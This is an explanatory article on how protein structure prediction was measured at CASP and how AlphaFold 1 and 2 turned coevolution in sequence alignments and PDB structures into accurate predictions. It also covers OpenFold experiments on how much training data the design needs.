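If pairs of leucines lie 6 Å apart twice as often as chance would predict, a pair at that distance lowers the score by 0.69kT, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. The formula comes from statistical mechanics, in which a system at equilibrium spends more time in its low-energy states. The PDB is a collection of many different proteins, not a single system at equilibrium, so the score is not strictly an energy, but it is still useful for ranking candidates.

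Anfinsen had expected prediction to need both data and physical theory. At the end of his Nobel lecture, he based his hopes on the growing data about which sequences go with which structures and on better theories of the energies involved.

### How CASP measured success

To test all these methods, CASP's organizers ask laboratories for the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just solved or are about to solve. Participants typically have three weeks to submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2017) reports that 96 research groups entered 188 methods in the 2016 round, and that the organizers tested them on 82 structures.

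Assessors classify CASP targets as template-based if they have relatives of known structure, and as free-modeling if they have no detectable relatives in the PDB. The organizers pick challenging proteins. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a randomly chosen new PDB entry would usually be easier to predict than a CASP target.

The main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted backbone over the measured one and counts the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their correct positions. The score is the average of the four percentages:

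GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

Take an invented protein of ten amino acids, with errors of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 2.6, 3.5, 6 and 12 Å. Four of the ten are within 1 Å, six within 2 Å, eight within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å. The score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5. (The real program looks for the best overlay separately at each cutoff, but one overlay is enough to show the arithmetic.)

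The RMSD of the same prediction is about 4.5 Å, and most of it comes from the last amino acid. If that amino acid's error grew from 12 to 30 Å with the overlay unchanged, the RMSD would rise to 9.8 Å and GDT_TS would stay at 67.5. Assessors have used GDT_TS since 1998 because one badly placed segment does not dominate the score, as *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* explains. In their review of the 2018 contest, Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that, as a rule of thumb, predictions scoring above about 50 have the correct overall arrangement and those above about 75 have many atomic details right. Predictions scoring below 20 are mostly no better than random.

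GDT_TS can be harsh on proteins with several domains. If a program predicts two domains correctly but gets the angle between them wrong, no single overlay can match both. The local distance difference test (lDDT) avoids this problem by comparing distances within each structure. It takes pairs of atoms from different amino acids that are less than 15 Å apart in the experimental structure, and checks how closely the prediction reproduces each distance:

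lDDT = (F₀.₅ + F₁ + F₂ + F₄) / 4,

where F₀.₅ is the fraction of distances that are correct to within 0.5 Å, and so on. Suppose two atoms are 6.0 Å apart in the experiment and 7.3 Å apart in the prediction. The difference of 1.3 Å passes the 2 and 4 Å tests and fails the other two, so this pair earns half credit. A wrong angle between domains affects only the pairs near where they meet.

### Two decades of scores

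In 1994, the best predictions for difficult proteins scored below about 20. They improved quickly over the first few contests and then leveled off. From 2006 to 2014, the leading group's median GDT_TS on free-modeling targets stayed around 30 to 40, and in 2016 it was about 40. By the rule of thumb, the best group's typical prediction still didn't have the whole fold right.

These figures are only roughly comparable. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the free-modeling predictions in 2018, caution that the exact definition of a free-modeling target may vary from year to year. Small rises and falls may therefore reflect the choice of proteins. The leveling off is clearer, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues also found very limited overall improvement in most of the contests before 2018, although they saw progress in specific areas.

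One of those areas was predicting contacts, pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein. Researchers inferred them from coevolution, correlated changes at two positions across related proteins. *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* (Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2017) reports that predicted contacts reached an average precision of 47% in 2016, meaning that nearly half of them were real. When the assessors added these contacts to Rosetta's calculations for 14 free-modeling targets, GDT_TS improved by up to 26%.

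### What machine learning beat

Neural networks overtook these methods in 2018 and 2020. The older methods combined approximate physics with a limited search and with templates, fragments and statistics from the PDB, so overtaking them was not a clear victory of machine learning over mechanistic theory. CASP also did not test how well an accurate simulation of every atom would have performed, because nobody could run one for most targets.

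The low scores also don't show which part of the mixture was at fault. Couteiral blames both crude energy functions and the huge number of shapes to search, many of them false minima. The Rosetta experiment suggests that the search was a large part of the problem, because the program found better structures when it was given some contacts. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* describes a similar result for molecular dynamics, which accurately predicted the structures of some small proteins in CASP when researchers guided it with partly reliable contacts. Neither result fully separates the two explanations, since contact information can also penalize a wrong shape that a faulty energy function would favor.

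The contest didn't refute Anfinsen's hypothesis, because free energy could still determine how proteins fold even if a program can predict their structures without calculating it. The physicists and the machine-learning engineers were also sometimes the same people. John Jumper, who later led the work on AlphaFold 2, co-wrote *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study run on Anton.

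In practice, though, machine learning did work better. Biologists needed structures for proteins of ordinary size. An ideal calculation might have produced them, but biologists couldn't run one, and decades of work on energies and search had not reliably supplied structures when there was no template.

The PDB alone was not enough either. It already held around 140,000 structures in 2018, by couteiral's count, and the programs that had stalled at a score of about 40 used much the same collection. Their designers had decided in advance what to take from it, such as a template, a nine-amino-acid fragment or a table of distances. The programs had no way to use the more complex relationships between sequence and structure that were also in the archive.

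## How does AlphaFold turn recorded structures into predictions?

DeepMind's engineers combined the PDB with a much larger collection of sequences from proteins whose structures nobody had measured. Comparing enough related sequences can often reveal which parts of a protein touch. The engineers trained a network to predict structures from this evidence, using the structures in the PDB as the correct answers.

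### Finding contacts in related sequences

As species diverge, a protein's sequence usually changes more than its fold. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) lines up related sequences so that each column holds the same position in every protein. Here is an invented alignment of four very short ones:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | A | K | G | L | S | E |
| Species B | A | K | G | V | T | E |
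| Species C | A | E | G | L | T | K |
| Species D | A | E | G | V | S | K |

Columns 2 and 6 change together. K is lysine, which is positively charged, and E is glutamate, which is negatively charged. If the two positions touch in the folded protein, their charges attract. A mutation from K to E at position 2 would put two negative charges side by side, and a second mutation at position 6 would restore the attraction. This pattern is called coevolution, and according to couteiral, the idea of using it to predict structures dates to 1994.

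To measure coevolution, a program compares how often two amino acids occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

c_ij(a,b) = f_ij(a,b) − f_i(a) f_j(b).

Here f_i(a) is the fraction of sequences with amino acid a at position i, and f_ij(a,b) is the fraction with a at position i and b at position j. For K at position 2 and E at position 6, the result is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For K at position 2 and L at position 4, it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

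Correlation alone proved a poor guide to contacts, because two positions can vary together when both touch a third. Suppose position A touches B and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. Each position has one of two equally common letters. If A and B match in 80% of sequences, and so do B and C, then A and C will match in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of sequences, compared with 50% for unrelated positions. A program that ranks pairs by correlation could therefore wrongly report a contact between A and C.

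The solution came from statistical physics. Instead of scoring each pair separately, researchers fit one model to the whole alignment. The Potts model gives every possible sequence a probability. Ekeberg, Lövkvist and colleagues (2012), in *Improved contact prediction in proteins*, write it as

P(σ₁, …, σ_N) = (1/Z) exp[ Σᵢ hᵢ(σᵢ) + Σ_{i<j} J_ij(σᵢ, σⱼ) ].

N is the number of positions, and σᵢ is the amino acid at position i. σᵢ has 21 possible values, one for each of the 20 amino acids and one for a gap in the alignment. hᵢ(σᵢ) is higher for amino acids that are more likely at position i, apart from the influence of other positions. J_ij(σᵢ, σⱼ) is the direct coupling, which is higher for pairs of amino acids that occur together at positions i and j more often than the rest of the model predicts. Z is the sum of the exponential over all possible sequences, and dividing by it makes the probabilities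 add up to one.

Researchers choose h and J so that the model reproduces the frequencies f_i and f_ij in the alignment. In the three-position example, the A-B and B-C couplings already account for the 68%, so the A-C coupling can be zero. *From principal component to direct coupling analysis of coevolution in proteins* (2012) points out that without the J terms, the model would be only a table of which amino acids are common at each position.

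Nobody can fit this model exactly to a protein of realistic length, because Z has too many terms. For the 56 amino acids of the protein G domain, it would have about 10⁷⁴. One approximation puts the correlations into a matrix, inverts it and reverses the signs. If the two letters in the example are coded as +1 and −1, the correlations are 0.6 for the touching pairs and 0.36 for A and C. The inverted matrix gives couplings of about 0.94 for the touching pairs and exactly zero for A and C. Ekeberg and colleagues used a different approximation, pseudolikelihood, which predicts each position from all the others and so avoids calculating Z. It identified contacts more accurately than the matrix method.

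Each pair of positions still has a whole table of couplings. *Inverse statistical problems* (2017) describes a way to reduce each table to one score by adding up the squares of its entries. A program can then predict that the highest-scoring pairs are in contact.

Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011), in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, asked whether such contacts were enough to determine a fold. They chose 15 proteins with 48 to 258 amino acids in the alignment and used no templates or fragments from the PDB. For each protein, they converted the strongest couplings into distance limits, built at least 400 candidate structures and ranked them without using the measured structure. In 14 of the 15 cases, the top candidate was within 4.9 Å of the measured structure over at least about two-thirds of the chain. In the other case, the match covered less than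 half of the chain.

The folds were approximate, but much of the information in them came from sequences alone. The method needed large alignments, and each of the 15 families had about 2,000 to 72,000 sequences. Some strongly coupled positions also do not touch, for example because both help the protein bind to a partner.

### The first AlphaFold

By 2018, several groups were using neural networks to improve contact predictions. At CASP that year, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, three of them went further and predicted the distances between amino acids. A contact prediction indicates only whether two amino acids are close, while a predicted distance also helps to place pairs that are farther apart.

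One of the three was DeepMind's AlphaFold, now usually called AlphaFold 1. Its engineers reduced each alignment to statistics, including coevolution scores, and used these as the network's input. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains that, for every pair of amino acids, the network estimated the probability that the distance between them fell within each of 64 ranges between 2 and 22 Å. Each range was therefore about 0.3 Å wide. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* reports that the network had 21 million adjustable numbers and learned from roughly 29,000 proteins.

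A second program turned the probabilities into a structure. It assigned high energy to unlikely distances, using roughly the same formula as Rosetta's statistical potentials. It used the network's probabilities for each pair of amino acids instead of average frequencies from the whole archive, so every protein had its own energy function. The program then adjusted the backbone angles in small steps that lowered the total energy. *Deep Learning in Proteomics* notes that the program also used a term from Rosetta to keep atoms from overlapping.

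AlphaFold 1's median GDT_TS on free-modeling targets was 58.9, compared with about 40 for the best group in 2016. CASP also ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average for its target. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold 1's z-scores on the free-modeling targets added up to 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the second-place group. AlphaFold 1 clearly won, but its typical prediction still got only the overall arrangement right.

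The design had two weaknesses. The network could not recover information lost when the engineers reduced the alignment to statistics. The distances it predicted could also be inconsistent with one another. The protein G domain has 1,540 pairs of amino acids but only about 110 main backbone angles, so most sets of 1,540 distances don't correspond to any possible structure. The second program then had to produce a structure that matched the distances only approximately, and the network did not learn from the errors this introduced.

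### CASP in 2020

DeepMind entered a completely different network, AlphaFold 2, in the next contest. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4 over all targets and 87 on free-modeling targets. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that on the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 when the best of the other groups scored below 60.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (Å) for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 Å for the next best method. With side groups included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

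The assessors knew the entrants only by number. Nick Grishin, an assessor, told a meeting that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow." Experimental data soon gave a reason to rule out cheating, since AlphaFold 2 could not have copied answers that laboratories did not yet have. Couteiral recounts that two laboratories realized they had misread their own measurements after comparing them with the predictions. A third had failed for two years to solve a structure from its crystallography data, then solved it in an afternoon by starting from the prediction.

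*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold2 did badly on five of roughly 100 targets, scoring below 70. Three were parts of larger complexes, and their shapes may depend on partners missing from the input. Researchers had determined the other two structures by NMR, and either the measurements or the predictions could have been wrong.

Jumper and colleagues also tested the network on structures that the PDB had released after their training data ended. For 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. The error was larger than at CASP, partly because they scored whole chains, where a wrong angle between two domains adds to the error. But the test showed that the network was also accurate beyond CASP's 87 domains. Later CASP entrants had little room to improve on this accuracy. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning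 in Computational Structure Biology* found a small gain for single proteins by 2022 and almost none after that, even with AlphaFold 3 available.

### From a sequence to a pair of tables

The first step in predicting a structure with AlphaFold 2 is to find relatives of the target protein, using standard programs that search several databases for similar sequences and align them. The largest database, the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), contains about 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. Many come from metagenomics, in which biologists sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without first identifying the organisms. The search can be the slow part of a prediction, because a single thorough alignment can take several hours, according to Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023) in *OpenProteinSet*.

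Another program searches the PDB for related proteins and supplies the coordinates of a few as templates. The templates are optional, and DeepMind trained some versions of the network without them.

The network then sets up two tables. The first, the MSA representation, has a row for each sequence in the alignment and a column for each position in the target. The second, the pair representation, has a row and a column for each position, so every cell concerns two amino acids. For the protein G domain, it has 56 × 56 = 3,136 cells. Each cell in either table contains a list of numbers, which the network repeatedly revises. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning in advance, but by the end the pair representation contains enough information to predict the distance between any two amino acids.

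### The Evoformer

The main part of the network, the Evoformer, is a stack of 48 blocks. Each block updates both tables and passes them to the next.

The MSA representation changes mainly through attention, a technique from language models that controls how much information each item takes from every other item. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that position i gives to position j within a sequence is

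w_ij = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ + b_ij) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ + b_im).

The network learns during training how to calculate the lists qᵢ and kⱼ from the cells for the two positions. The added number b_ij comes from the pair representation. If that representation already suggests that two positions are close, b_ij can increase the flow of information between them. Attention also operates down the columns, so information can pass between different species' versions of the same position.

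The MSA representation updates the pair representation in turn. For positions i and j, the network takes each sequence's cells in those two columns, multiplies every number in one cell by every number in the other, and combines the results over all the sequences. If each cell contained only zeros and a single one marking which amino acid was present, the result would be a count of how often each pair of amino acids occurred together, the same information the Potts model starts from. AlphaFold 2 repeats this operation in every block, using numbers it has learned to compute, so its designers did not have to choose a coevolution statistic.

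The pair representation also has to describe something that could exist in three dimensions. If amino acid i is 5 Å from k, and k is 5 Å from j, then i and j cannot be more than 10 Å apart. The engineers therefore arranged the updates around triangles. In simplified form, one of them is

z_ij ← z_ij + Σₖ a_ik ⊙ b_jk.

Here z_ij is the cell for i and j, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The network computes the lists a_ik and b_jk from the cells for the other two sides of the triangle. The sum runs over every third amino acid k. The formula gives the network the information it needs to learn limits like the 10 Å one, but does not enforce them. It might also help with indirect correlation, since the update for A and C depends on how each relates to B.

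A second triangle update uses attention, and the third side of the triangle helps set the attention weights. The engineers had designed the multiplication as a replacement for this attention that needed less computation. A network with either update alone could predict accurate structures, but the two together worked better.

### Placing the atoms

The structure module converts the tables into coordinates. It represents each amino acid's backbone as a rigid triangle of three atoms, a nitrogen and two carbons. Each triangle has a rotation Rᵢ and a position tᵢ. All the triangles start at the origin, facing the same way. *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* explains that the module then moves them in eight rounds, using the same learned calculation each time.

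During these moves, the triangles don't have to stay joined. A real chain cannot break, but a program that kept it intact would have to shift many amino acids to correct one. Moving the triangles independently lets the module improve every region at once. Later in training, the engineers added a penalty for broken bonds and impossible angles.

The module's attention mechanism takes the triangles' positions into account but gives the same result if the whole protein is turned or moved. The network therefore doesn't need to learn the same structure separately in every orientation. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side groups, which determine where the remaining atoms go.

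AlphaFold 2 then feeds its results back into the Evoformer and repeats most of the process, normally for four passes in all. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling and say it improved accuracy markedly with little extra training time.

To see how the predicted structure developed, AlphaFold's developers trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks while leaving the main network unchanged. With four passes through the network, this gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein. For LmrP, a bacterial protein, the network had the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, from SARS-CoV-2, it rearranged the helices and strands many times and needed nearly all the blocks. The extra modules were an early kind of trained interpreter, because they turned the network's activations into structures that people could check. The sequence of structures doesn't necessarily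 follow the route a real protein chain takes when it folds.

As an optional last step, AlphaFold 2 adjusts the atoms with a conventional force field. This removes small errors in bond geometry but does not improve the GDT_TS or lDDT scores.

### Learning from the archive

During training, the network predicts a structure that is already in the PDB, and a formula called the loss measures the error. The training program then changes the network's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the loss. AlphaFold 2's main loss is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). Apart from a constant factor, it is the average over all triangles k and atoms i of

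min(c, ‖Rₖ⁻¹(xᵢ − tₖ) − R*ₖ⁻¹(x*ᵢ − t*ₖ)‖).

The position of atom i is xᵢ, and the symbols with stars come from the measured structure. The expression Rₖ⁻¹(xᵢ − tₖ) gives the atom's position relative to triangle k. FAPE therefore compares the predicted and measured positions of every atom relative to every amino acid. The constant c caps the penalty so that a few very large errors don't dominate.

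FAPE also distinguishes a structure from its mirror image, which has the same distances between atoms. Proteins normally come in only one of the two forms, so Marks and colleagues, who worked from distances, needed a separate test to discard candidates with the wrong handedness.

The network also trains on other tasks. In one, it predicts distances from the pair representation, much as AlphaFold 1 did. In another, the program hides or changes some of the amino acids in the alignment, and the network has to restore them. This task needs no measured structure, and it encourages the network to learn how positions vary together.

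The training set consisted of structures that the PDB had released by April 30, 2018. Many were near-duplicates, so the engineers grouped chains that were at least 40% identical and made each chain's chance of being chosen inversely proportional to the size of its group. The hundreds of variants of T4 lysozyme would therefore count for little more than a single protein. The main stage of training used about 10 million examples, each a stretch of up to 256 amino acids. This stage took about a week on 128 of Google's specialized processor cores, followed by four days of further training on longer stretches.

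Couteiral estimates that the same computation would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices, excluding salaries and failed attempts. That is far less than the estimated $21 billion cost of replacing the archive.

### Estimating its own errors

AlphaFold 2 gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called the predicted lDDT (pLDDT). In training, the program compares the predicted structure with the measured one from the archive, calculates the lDDT around each amino acid, and trains a small network to predict that value from the activations.

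Jumper and colleagues tested it on 10,795 recent chains. The best-fitting line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17,

so the predicted and actual scores agreed closely on average. The correlation was 0.76, and individual proteins could be well above or below the line. A user can still tell which predictions, and which parts of them, are likely to be reliable without having a measured structure.

Low scores also turned out to have a biological meaning, as they were linked to disordered regions. In EMBL's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe*, Jumper recalls that the team could not explain the long stretches of low confidence in many predictions. They found the link when they consulted the notes in UniProt, the standard public database of protein sequences.

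### Training on predictions

The confidence score also let DeepMind's team enlarge the training set through self-distillation, in which engineers use a trained network to label new examples and then train another network on them. The team predicted structures for 355,993 varied sequences, most of which would have had no measured structure. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB.

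A network can improve by training on another network's predictions, partly because the second network has a harder task. The first network used the full alignment for each sequence, but the second received only some of the aligned sequences and a stretch of the chain. To reach the same answer, it had to learn to make better use of less evidence. The filter also removed many of the first network's mistakes, though it could miss those made with high confidence.

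Jumper and colleagues say that self-distillation improved accuracy considerably, but that the design can reach high accuracy with the PDB alone. Self-distillation let DeepMind get more out of the archive, but DeepMind still needed the archive because a first network had to learn from measured structures before it could produce useful labels.

DeepMind did not release the alignments it used to train AlphaFold 2, so Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt them, including about 270,000 for self-distillation. They then trained a copy of AlphaFold 2, called OpenFold, and compared the two on 90 domains from the 2022 contest. OpenFold's mean GDT_TS was 73.8 and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6, which shows that another group can use the published method to reach similar accuracy. The test was not fully independent, because Ahdritz and colleagues saved money by using the original AlphaFold 2 to label the self-distillation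 set.

### Which ingredients mattered?

AlphaFold 2 draws on measured structures, unlabeled sequences and knowledge that its designers built in. To find out what its components contributed, Jumper and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed or changed one part, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. They tested accuracy on the 87 CASP domains and on 2,261 recent chains with little similarity to known structures. No single component accounted for the network's success. *Starting at Go* describes the contributions as largely adding up to the whole.

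The PDB's structures supplied the coordinates for the loss, the correct values for the confidence score, and the templates. The templates mattered least. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* (Jänes and Beltrao, 2024) says that removing them had minimal impact. AlphaFold 2 had learned most of what it needed from the archive during training. None of these ablations shows how many structures the training required, but other researchers later tested that by retraining OpenFold on smaller sets.

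AlphaFold used unlabeled sequences in its alignments, in the task of restoring hidden amino acids, and in self-distillation. Jumper and colleagues tested the alignments by predicting the CASP proteins again with fewer databases. The mean GDT_TS fell by 0.4 without BFD, by 0.7 without MGnify, another metagenomic collection, and by 6.1 without both. The two databases overlap, so either could largely make up for the loss of the other, and removing only one made it look unimportant. Other ablations that remove a single part could have the same problem.

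Most of that 6.1-point drop came from a few proteins that each lost more than 20 points. AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when a typical position in the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, after an adjustment for near-duplicates. Beyond about 100, more sequences help little. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network uses the alignment to find roughly the right structure and can then refine it without much help from the alignment.

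The designers built their knowledge of geometry, chemistry and evolution into the architecture and the loss instead of writing rules for particular folds. This knowledge included the facts that distances have to satisfy the triangle inequality, that rotating a protein does not change its shape, that the backbone consists of nearly rigid units, and that related sequences are informative about structure. AlphaFold 2 places hydrogen bonds well, for instance, although no part of its score rewards them. Jumper and colleagues say these choices let the network learn much more efficiently from the limited data in the PDB.

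The three sources are hard to rank because each depended on the others. A Potts model could find many contacts from sequences alone, but the resulting structures were rough. Earlier programs had most of the same structures as AlphaFold 2 and scored far lower. Couteiral gives most of the credit to AlphaFold 2's ability to extract coevolution from alignments. Jumper has said that "public data were essential to the development of AlphaFold," and he praised the careful curation of the databases. The PDB was only one of two large public collections that AlphaFold 2 needed, which matters to anyone planning a catalog as training data. The other collection held protein sequences. It had more than 10,000 times as many entries, and none of them required anyone to determine a structure.

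### The catalog that AlphaFold produced

In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) opened the AlphaFold Database, a free collection of predicted structures. It began with about 350,000 structures, covering most human proteins among others, and grew to nearly 1 million in January 2022. Later that year, it expanded to more than 200 million, covering almost every protein sequence in UniProt. By September 2026, EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* listed a total of over 260 million.

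The AlphaFold database is much closer to exhaustive than the PDB, but most of its structures resemble known ones. Jänes and Beltrao describe an analysis that grouped 217 million of the predictions by shape and found 2.27 million groups with more than one member. About 31% of these groups probably represented new structures, but they contained only 4% of the proteins in the database. This fits the view that a sample of proteins can represent most of the rest, though it is not an independent count of what exists in nature, because AlphaFold 2 could have missed some unfamiliar folds.

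Until 2026, the main database contained only single protein chains, although many proteins work in groups. EMBL-EBI announced on March 16 in *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold Database* (2026) that it had begun to add complexes. Working with the chipmaker Nvidia and Martin Steinegger's group at Seoul National University, it had calculated about 30 million. According to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, 1.7 million of these went into the database as high-confidence predictions of homodimers, which are pairs of identical proteins. Another 18 million homodimers had lower confidence scores and were available only as a list and a bulk download, so fewer than one in ten homodimers met the standard for the main collection. The rest of the 30 million were heterodimers, pairs of different proteins, which the team was still assessing.

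Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* reports that recreating the data would take about 17 million hours on graphics processors. In September 2026, EMBL-EBI added complexes from viruses that affect human health. A search of proteins from 2,812 viruses yielded 5,279 high-confidence heterodimers and 2,749 homodimers, and another research group contributed 4,681 more homodimers.

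These entries look much like those in the PDB, but they are predictions. Sameer Velankar, who leads the EMBL-EBI team that manages the database, cautioned in The Scientist that the predicted complexes may not show exactly how two proteins interact. Biologists can report errors, but they need an experiment or other independent evidence to recognize one. Engineers have nevertheless begun to train other models on predicted structures. One is ESM-IF, which reverses AlphaFold's task by proposing sequences for a given backbone.

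## How much of the archive did AlphaFold need?

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 132,000 different protein chains, which laboratories had spent decades measuring. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) tested how many of these chains the design needed by retraining their copy of AlphaFold 2, also called OpenFold, on small parts of the archive. It kept most of its early accuracy with less than a tenth of the chains. Every version still had alignments of related sequences, so this result applies only when many such sequences are available.

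### Training on smaller samples

The researchers drew random samples of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 chains and trained a network from scratch on each sample. They kept the architecture, the loss and the alignments the same. They left out self-distillation because its labels come from a network that has already learned from the whole archive. They also trained versions with and without templates, but templates made little difference on average, even with few chains.

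One complete training run takes about 50,000 hours on graphics processors, which was too much computing to repeat for every network. OpenFold reaches about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of that time, so the researchers could stop each run after roughly 7,000 steps. In each step, the network processes about 130 examples and then updates its parameters once. A network trained on a sample of 1,000 chains would have processed each chain about 900 times.

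Ahdritz and colleagues tested the networks on nearly 200 recent PDB structures from CAMEO, a project that continuously evaluates prediction programs. They measured accuracy with a version of lDDT that uses only the central carbon atom of each amino acid. The network trained on the full archive peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. The network trained on 10,000 chains, or 7.6% of the archive, had passed 0.81 after 7,000 steps. They plotted the scores for the other samples but didn't list them all. Accuracy fell gradually as the samples shrank, to 0.64 with 1,000 chains.

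The first AlphaFold had a median score of 0.62 at CASP in 2018. From this, Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 2's design needs only a hundredth of the data its predecessor did. That probably overstates the difference, because the two scores come from different proteins, and CASP's organizers choose difficult ones. The factor of 100 also assumes that the first AlphaFold trained on more than 100,000 chains, while another count puts its training set at about 29,000 proteins. Still, a network trained on 1,000 chains did surprisingly well.

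At the average cost per structure assumed in the estimate for replacing the whole PDB, a smaller archive of 10,000 structures would cost about $1 billion, roughly what the Protein Structure Initiative received. A project with that budget might have produced enough structures to train a fairly accurate network, provided that someone had already designed the network.

### Leaving out whole groups of folds

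A random sample of the archive is smaller but still varied. To reduce the variety, Ahdritz and colleagues used CATH, the database that sorts protein domains by shape. Its broadest level is the class, which depends mainly on whether a domain consists of helices, sheets or both. Each class contains several architectures, the general ways helices and sheets can pack together. Each architecture contains several topologies, which also reflect how the chain connects the helices and sheets, and correspond roughly to folds. The study's domains covered 4 classes, 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies.

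The researchers set aside 100 topologies for testing and removed every chain that contained one of them from the training data. They then trained networks on all the remaining topologies, half of them, a tenth and a twentieth. They did the same with architectures, after setting aside five. None of these networks used templates, which could have revealed the missing shapes. For a fair comparison, the researchers also scored all the networks on the CAMEO structures:

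| Share of the remaining groups used in training | Selected by topology | Selected by architecture |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| Half | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| A tenth | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| A twentieth | 0.567 | 0.586 |

The variety of the training chains mattered more than their number. Training on about 2,000 chains from a twentieth of the topologies gave a score of 0.567, while training on 1,000 chains from the whole archive gave 0.64. The archive did not have to be complete, though, since leaving out half of the topologies lowered the score by only 0.02.

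The networks could also predict shapes that were missing from their training data. One had trained on a single architecture and still scored nearly 0.6 on architectures it had never processed. In the most extreme test, the researchers trained one network on 15,400 chains from the class of mostly helical proteins and another on 21,100 from the class made mostly of sheets. Both scored above 0.7 on domains that contained helices and sheets. (The classes are not pure, so each network had a few examples of the other kind.)

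On two test proteins, each of these networks made errors with the kind of structure it was not trained on, but neither failed completely. Lsi1, a channel from rice, is almost all helices. The network trained on helical proteins predicted it accurately, while the network trained on sheets misaligned the helices and added a false sheet. TMED1, a human protein, is mostly sheets. The network trained on sheets predicted it reasonably well, while the network trained on helical proteins failed to form the sheets properly and put a small helix where none belonged.

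Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that OpenFold learns mostly from local patterns, such as short fragments and single helices, and not from whole folds. This would explain why it can be trained without many of the folds, since the same pieces recur in others. The order in which it learned is consistent with this. After 1,000 steps of an ordinary training run, GDT_TS was above 50 for stretches of ten amino acids and below 10 for whole proteins. But folds still matter for putting the pieces together. When they reduced the variety of the training data, accuracy dropped more for whole structures than for short fragments, so a local score like lDDT understates the loss.

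### Limits of the experiments

The networks in these experiments had not finished learning. OpenFold averages 0.91 on the CAMEO structures after full training on the whole archive with self-distillation, so a score of 0.81 is still well short. The short runs don't show whether 10,000 chains would be enough to reach 0.91. Ahdritz and colleagues also point out that networks trained this briefly don't learn the rarer kinds of local structure and are poor at ranking candidate structures for the same protein. Later parts of training may depend more on the size of the archive.

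The smaller samples also kept most of the other information that AlphaFold 2 used. Each chain still came with its alignment, which contains a lot of structural information. Marks and colleagues had shown this by working out approximate folds from sequences alone. Ahdritz and colleagues say that AlphaFold 2 learns how alignments, rather than single sequences, relate to structures. They caution that nobody had shown the design would work on problems without a coevolutionary signal.

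DeepMind's engineers also used the full archive to design AlphaFold 2, choosing its components by training networks on the PDB and checking which ones predicted best. A biologist with 1,000 structures and no AlphaFold 2 to copy would have had much less evidence for making those choices. The test structures came from the PDB too, so they over-represented proteins whose structures laboratories could solve. The scores therefore don't measure how well a network trained on a small sample would predict the structures of proteins that the archive rarely covers.

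### Were the sequences more important?

If training on 10,000 structures gives most of the accuracy of training on 132,000, the other large collection, of protein sequences, may explain more of AlphaFold's success. Couteiral argued this in August 2026, adding that progress has slowed since AlphaFold 2 because there is little more to gain from coevolution.

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, is a co-folding model: it predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. Coevolution is strongest within a single protein and nearly as strong between proteins that have long worked together. It is much weaker between proteins and DNA, and essentially absent between a protein and a drug, because a drug has no evolutionary relatives. According to couteiral, co-folding models become unreliable where coevolution is weak or absent.

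Similar drugs are a poor substitute for related sequences. Chemists estimate there are about 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, and a very small change can alter how well one binds. Couteiral gives the example of two molecules related to the anti-inflammatory drug doramapimod. They differ by a single methyl group (one carbon atom and its hydrogens), but one is 250 times as potent as the other.

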